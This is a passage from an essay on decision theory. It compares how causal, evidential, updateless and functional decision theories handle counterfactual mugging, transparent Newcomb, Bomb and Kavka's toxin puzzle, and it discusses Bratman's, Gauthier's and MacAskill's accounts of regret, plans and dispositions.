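Cooper and colleagues also show that their method can fail if the other party's choices at different times are not independent, or if a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in the response. Suppose Omega can read the agent's exact probability of paying, and gives her the prize on heads if that probability is at least 90%. Her best policy is to pay with a probability of exactly 90%, whether the prize is $10,000 or $20,000. CDT lets her randomise only if paying and refusing look equally good, and they can't look equally good for both prizes unless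 her beliefs about who she is change with the size of the prize. Cooper and colleagues exclude such beliefs. They also prove that, in some problem with a jump, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable to CDT. "Reasonable" here means that she takes seriously any exact copy of her who might exist, and gives no credence to positions that have no chance of occurring.

For predictors who don't simulate anyone, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as she does, even a forecast. If Omega forecasts by studying her brain, she can then give herself even odds of being the forecast, and paying is again worth $4,950. But their suggestion equally allows her to put the probability at two-thirds, provided she halves the effect she expects her act to have if she is the forecast, and she should still pay. Since she can set these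 odds as she likes, they seem to be a way of calculating the best policy rather than a belief about whether she is the forecast.

The rule also lets her give some credence to being someone who sees different things. Cooper and colleagues explain that without this, CDT could miss the best policy when twins wear shoes of different colours. A woman looking at her own red shoes would have to give some credence to being the twin in blue ones. Few critics of paying will accept this, and they have little reason to, since the "best policy" in these results is the best by EDT's standard. A follower of CDT who sees no point in planning to pay once the forecast exists doesn't need beliefs that would justify paying.

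### A full box and a bomb

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, whether the agent should think she is real or simulated depends on what she expects to do. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates her seeing a full box B. If she would take both boxes on seeing B full, she will never see it full in reality, so if she does see it full, she must be the simulation. She should then take only B, so that the real agent gets the million. If she expects to take only B, she gives herself even odds of being real, and leaving the $1,000 still gains the real agent about $499,000 in expectation. So an agent who cares about the real agent's money leaves the $1,000 in both cases.

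The answer is less clear in Bomb. Dai notes in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, an agent who sees one knows that she is real, and the case is then no problem for UDT. But if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

Another commenter says that in this case she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. But she is almost certainly the simulation only if she was going to take Left anyway. If she would take Right, the simulated agent also takes Right, the predictor places the bomb, and the real agent sees it too.

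| What she sees | What she expects to do | Chance that she is real | Better act for the real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B full | Take only B | 50% | Take only B |
| B full | Take both | 0% | Take only B |
| A bomb in Left | Take Right | 50% | Take Right |
| A bomb in Left | Take Left | about 1 in 10²⁴ | Take Left |

An agent who expects to take Right should stick with it, because taking Left would mean accepting an even chance of burning the real agent to death to save her $100. An agent who expects to take Left runs almost no risk by doing so. CDT permits both choices, as it permits several policies against the forgetful twin. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, but an agent who takes Right has no regret after observation either.

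Dai is concerned with an agent who is selfish in what he calls an indexical way, so she cares about whoever "I" turns out to be. She reasons that if she is the simulation, nothing she does will matter to her, and if she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. UDT can't give this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". In effect, UDT requires her to care about her copies. Dai thinks this counts against applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not against using it to design an AI, which doesn't need them.

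One reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left, so taking Right only shows that she missed a chance to commit. Dai agreed that she would want this, but since she hadn't committed, he could see no argument against her taking Right unless her selfish values are themselves mistaken. The reader accepted this and suggested that she could follow UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only those copies who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb, so that UDT would recommend Right. Dai answered that she would then no longer be selfish in the original way, and might hesitate to adopt such odd values.

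### Where the regret is still certain

The agent regains her certainty if the predictor doesn't use a simulation, and MacAskill could change Bomb in this way without weakening his argument. But if he keeps a simulated agent who has all the same evidence, he can't stipulate that this evidence shows the agent she is real, because the simulated agent would draw the same conclusion and be wrong.

A weaker form of the objection also applies to a selfish agent who may be a simulation. She can't be certain that she will regret paying Omega, but she knows that paying may cost her $100 and can't benefit her.

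In Nesov's original version of counterfactual mugging, the agent can be certain of what she observes, because an honest Omega tells her that her paying will change nothing else in reality. That would be false if she were a simulation run after heads, since her paying would bring the real agent $10,000. An agent who trusts the description can therefore conclude that she is real, and anyone who still thinks she should pay has to defend paying as the best policy.

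## Should the test apply to the act, the plan or the kind of agent?

An agent who is certain that she is real and that the coin landed tails gets nothing in return for her $100. Critics of paying judge only the act of paying and say she should refuse, while followers of UDT judge the policy she would have chosen beforehand and say she should pay. Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two, often starting from a puzzle about someone who could earn a fortune by making a plan that she won't want to carry out.

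### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will detect whether she intends to. The money will already be in her account or not before the time comes to drink, and she is free to change her mind.

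If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract rules out outside help, such as hiring a hit man to kill her if she doesn't drink. Kavka thinks people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. An intention rests on reasons for the act itself, and by tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

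Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's illness. Someone who intends to drink and does so ends up $999,000 ahead of someone who never has the intention, and has a post-observation regret of $1,000. The sums are the same as in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. But the predictor forecasts what the agent will do, while the scanner only detects what she intends at midnight. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and later changed her mind would keep both the million and her health, though she couldn't have planned to do this.

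Kavka's conclusion also applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose a follower of CDT hears of the offer before Omega makes his forecast. She would gain by planning to pay, but she knows that after tails she will see no reason to pay, so she can't form the plan just by deciding to. Foreseen regret can therefore stop her from making the plan unless she has a contract or some other device that penalizes refusal.

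### Being glad at the plan's end

People sometimes carry out intentions that they would drop if they reconsidered. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, explains why this can be rational when someone resists temptation but not when she drinks the toxin.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a person who wants to work after dinner and has a rule of drinking only one glass of wine. Halfway through the meal she briefly prefers a second glass, just this once. Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of sticking to plans, because people need them to organise their lives. Normally the presumption gives way to a clear preference at the time of action, since otherwise she would be keeping the rule for its own sake. Here the presumption can still hold, because she knows she would regret the second glass later and would be glad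 to have refused it.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide this "no regret condition" into two parts: at the plan's end, the agent will be glad if she stuck to the plan, and will regret it if she didn't. *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (Hinchman 2014) explains the plan's end as the point after which her attitude to the act won't change. The rule about wine meets both parts of the condition, and the intention to drink the toxin meets neither. If she drinks the toxin, she will lie ill with a million dollars in the bank and wish she had poured it away, and if she pours it away, she will be glad she did.

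Bratman measures an agent's regret by the preferences she will have later. At dinner she would regret refusing the wine, but tomorrow she would regret having drunk it, so on his view she should refuse. Arntzenius's principle of Desire Reflection gives the same advice, because at dinner she wants wine that she expects to wish she hadn't drunk.

But if her preferences stay the same and she has nothing more to learn, her regret at the plan's end is the same as her regret after the observation. After tails she will regret paying and would be glad to have refused, so paying fails Bratman's condition. For such an agent, the condition never favours the best policy over the best act. It helps with weakness of will, but it doesn't provide a middle position on Omega.

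Parfit's hitchhiker shows that applying the test to the act can leave an agent much worse off. A driver will rescue her from the desert only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 in the city. Once there, she is glad that she planned to pay, since the plan probably saved her life. But the test compares paying with not paying now that she has arrived, so if she cares only about her life and her money, she shouldn't pay. If she knows this in the desert, she can't sincerely intend to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat her rescuer could pass the test by paying, but then the shame belongs among her payoffs.

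Hinchman agrees with much of Bratman's approach but asks why an agent's later regret should matter to her when she forms the intention. Bratman answers that planners normally identify with how they will see things afterwards. Hinchman compares forming an intention to telling one's later self a story in which the person who faces the temptation is a character. A defender of paying can ask why the later self's judgment should decide the matter, when the earlier self made the plan. The MIT notes mention a view on which the earlier self's judgment decides, and object that it treats the agent like a machine locked into its plan.

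### Better off than with no plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) compares carrying out a plan with never having made one. His main example, adapted from Hume, concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they helped each other harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he doesn't need a good reputation, and once he has had his neighbour's help, returning it would mean work with no benefit to him. If he considers only what each act will bring him from then on, he won't return the help. His neighbour, who can tell whether he is sincere, knows this, so each harvests alone.

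Gauthier concludes that the farmer has the wrong idea of what counts as a reason. When the time comes to carry out a plan, an agent should compare how well she now expects to do by carrying it out with how well she would have done had she never committed to it. If carrying it out is at least as good, she should do so. Otherwise the plan has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best for her from then on.

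The plan needn't have been the best one available. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something worth more than that to her, though the seller would have accepted $50. She should still pay the $100, because the deal is better for her than no deal. But if she promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise.

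By this test, a person who has formed the intention to drink the toxin should drink it, because she is better off ill with a million dollars than well without it. Gauthier points out that it would be worth spending a night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to get the money. So deciding to drink and skipping the night on the couch must be better still. Kavka's supporters can agree that deciding to drink would be rational and still call the drinking irrational. Gauthier replies that a rational person would then have to trick herself into forming the intention.

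Suppose an agent planned, before the predictor made his forecast, to leave the $1,000 if she saw box B full. By carrying out the plan she gets $1,000,000. Without it, the predictor would probably have left B empty and she would have got $1,000, though on average she would have got $11,000. So she should leave the $1,000. Suppose instead that she planned to pay Omega $100 if the coin landed tails, and it did. Without the plan she would have lost nothing, so she should refuse.

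She can see both the full box and the coin, but only the contents of the box depended on her plan. So when she asks what would have happened without the plan, she imagines box B empty but the coin still landing tails.

In symbols, let N be what she would now expect to have if she had never made the plan. Carrying it out by doing act a passes the test if u(a, x) ≥ N, which is the same as

R(a, x) ≤ max over b of u(b, x) − N.

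Gauthier thus allows her to regret the act by up to the amount that the plan has improved the best result now open to her. In front of the full box this limit is $1,001,000 − $11,000 = $990,000, and her regret is only $1,000. After tails the limit is zero, so the test allows her no regret.

These are the results for the cases so far, if she made her plan before anyone forecast her choice. Burning to death is assumed to be less bad than losing $10²⁶, and the blackmailer's mistakes are rare enough that refusing is the best policy.

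| Case | She carries out the plan | She never made it | Gauthier's test | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | $999,000 | $0 | Drink | Drink |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | −$1,000 | −$990,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, B full | $1,000,000 | $11,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | $9,900 | $0 | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse | Pay |
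| Mechanical blackmail, program run by mistake | −$1,000,000 | about −$1,000 | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb, bomb in Left | Burns to death | −$100 | Take Right | Take Left |

Gauthier defends following the best policy in the cases Demski calls all-upside, where the agent herself has benefited from the policy, but he agrees with the critic when the benefit went to someone she might have been.

If the test applies to the plan, it can require an agent to accept regret only if she made one. An agent who finds box B full without having considered the case beforehand has no plan to keep, so she should take both boxes. An agent who made the plan after the forecast should also take both, because B would have been full without the plan. An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 in all these situations.

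### When luck turns against the plan

Gauthier discusses a case much like counterfactual mugging. A farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone. If his neighbour helps him and he returns the help, he ends up with 8 if he is lucky (80% probability) and 0 if he isn't. That averages 6.4, so it seems worth assuring his neighbour that he will return the help. But if he is unlucky, returning it leaves him with 0, whereas he would have had 5 without giving the assurance, so he should break his word. He can therefore sincerely promise to return the help only if he is lucky. This promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to his neighbour, who declines because he gets 9 by harvesting alone. The farmer ends up with 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

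In earlier papers, Gauthier held that a plan worth making is worth carrying out even if it turns out badly, and he used this view to defend the rationality of deterrent threats. He abandoned the view because an agent whose threat has failed has learned that making the threat left her worse off. The farmer whose neighbour has helped him as expected has not learned that his plan left him worse off. By this reasoning, an agent who sees tails learns that her plan to pay was a mistake. A defender of paying will answer that the agent knew the coin might land tails when she chose the plan. Gauthier accepts that agents who follow his later view can't make some plans that would benefit them on average. He thinks no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time.

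One could avoid the farmer's loss by counting a chance of a benefit as a benefit in itself. The plan to pay would then have benefited the agent even on tails, by giving her a 50% chance of $10,000, so she should pay. A critic will say that this chance, like a losing lottery ticket, is worth nothing to her once she knows the result.

Gauthier himself allows for risk by judging general policies. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money by retaliating on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. The same reasoning applies to someone who starts a series of 100 coin bets with reliable predictors, winning $2 or losing $1 on each. After losing the first bet, she can expect to make $49.50 from the other 99 if she has a policy of paying and nothing otherwise, so she should pay the dollar.

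She might also pay Omega, if paying is part of a general policy of keeping such plans and that policy has already got her out of the desert. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who made them if they failed. However unlikely failure is, the loss would outweigh everything that person had gained from the policy. The same limit rules out taking Left when she can see the bomb there.

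Many people want both to pay Omega and to take Right, and a policy like this would let them do both. But it is hard to decide how much the policy should cover. A policy of paying only drivers would also have got her out of the desert and let her keep her $100. Gauthier says his account needs further refinement and gives no rule for choosing between a broad policy and a narrow one.

Parfit (2001) illustrates Gauthier's change of mind with an example. A man makes himself into someone who ignores threats, so that he won't become the slave of a person who regularly threatens to set off a bomb. The threatener can see that he has changed but, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational for the man to ignore the threat and die, because the disposition to ignore threats was the best one to acquire. Gauthier later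 held, in Parfit's words, that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that by acquiring it "we made our lives go better". The man has little reason to believe this if ignoring the threat will kill him, so the later view does not imply that ignoring it is rational.

### The right kind of person and the wrong act

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes judging acts and kinds of person separately, each by its own expected effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right act, but cooperating may still be part of the right character, for example if other people can tell what sort of person one is. MacAskill treats Parfit's hitchhiker similarly. She should be someone who would pay the driver, because such people usually get out of the desert, but paying once she is in the city is the wrong act, because it costs $1,000 and brings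 her nothing. On this view, her regret at paying shows that she acted wrongly but not that she has the wrong character.

Gauthier considers an opponent who holds much the same view and compares acts with beliefs. A belief that the evidence doesn't support can be useful to hold, but that doesn't make it true. Similarly, being willing to drink the toxin can benefit an agent without making it rational to drink. Gauthier replies that truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on their benefits, whereas acts have no comparable standard apart from the agent's aim. He thinks it better to understand rational deliberation in a way that doesn't defeat that aim. MacAskill denies that his view makes anything both rational and irrational, because the disposition and the act are different things.

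His advice is hard for the hitchhiker to use. Once she is in the city, she learns that paying is the wrong act. But if she is the kind of person who can act on this, the driver had a 99% chance of noticing and leaving her behind. The advice is therefore useful mainly to the few who deceived the driver. A causal theorist can reply that the advice is still correct, even if people who would follow it seldom reach the city.

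In counterfactual mugging, the right disposition also depends on what one knows. Before the toss, it is better to be someone who would pay. MacAskill says that the theory he would want his child to follow in Newcomb's problem depends on whether he knows what is in the boxes. By the same reasoning, a parent who knows that the coin landed tails would want his child to refuse to pay. If the agent first hears of the offer after the coin has landed, as in Nesov's version, MacAskill's approach may therefore favour neither the act of paying nor the disposition to pay.

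Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, judges an act by the disposition behind it. If the hitchhiker has the best disposition, paying is also the right act, and her regret doesn't count against it. This removes the awkward advice in the city, but Bomb is as much a problem for Fisher's theory as it is for FDT.

### A commitment to one's past self

Commitment theory, proposed in July 2026, accepts MacAskill's point that FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT. Its proponent suggests that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to be committed to. In the city, the hitchhiker can admit that she would be better off keeping the $1,000 and still pay, out of loyalty to the self who made the commitment. The proposal compares this to getting up early because one decided to the night before. She regrets losing the full $1,000 and may even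 call the payment irrational, but she thinks she acted correctly in another sense.

The commitment relies partly on feelings. In the proposal's version of Bomb, a terrified woman reaches for the box that would save her, stops because she would hate herself for betraying her past self, and burns to death. If she would find that self-hatred worse than burning, her payoffs are different from those in MacAskill's case, and a follower of CDT with the same feelings would do the same. If she wouldn't, she still needs a reason to be loyal to her past self. Most people can release themselves from promises they make to themselves, and Kavka notes that promising oneself to drink the toxin would help only "strange people who take pride in never releasing oneself" from such promises.

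A commitment also helps only with forecasts made after it. The proposal's reply is that hardly anyone has studied a person closely enough in the past for earlier forecasts to matter, so the commitment is worth making today. A follower of CDT can agree, since she would pay to bind herself before a forecast, but she will see no gain in committing to pay predictors who have already made their forecasts.

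She might also want an exception for ruin, like Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats, so that she could honour the commitment in the city and still take Right in Bomb. The exception would cost her only $100 there. It would cost her much more if she often met blackmailers like the one with the computer program, because they would know that she gives in when the threat is bad enough and could keep collecting $1,000 by threatening to ruin her.
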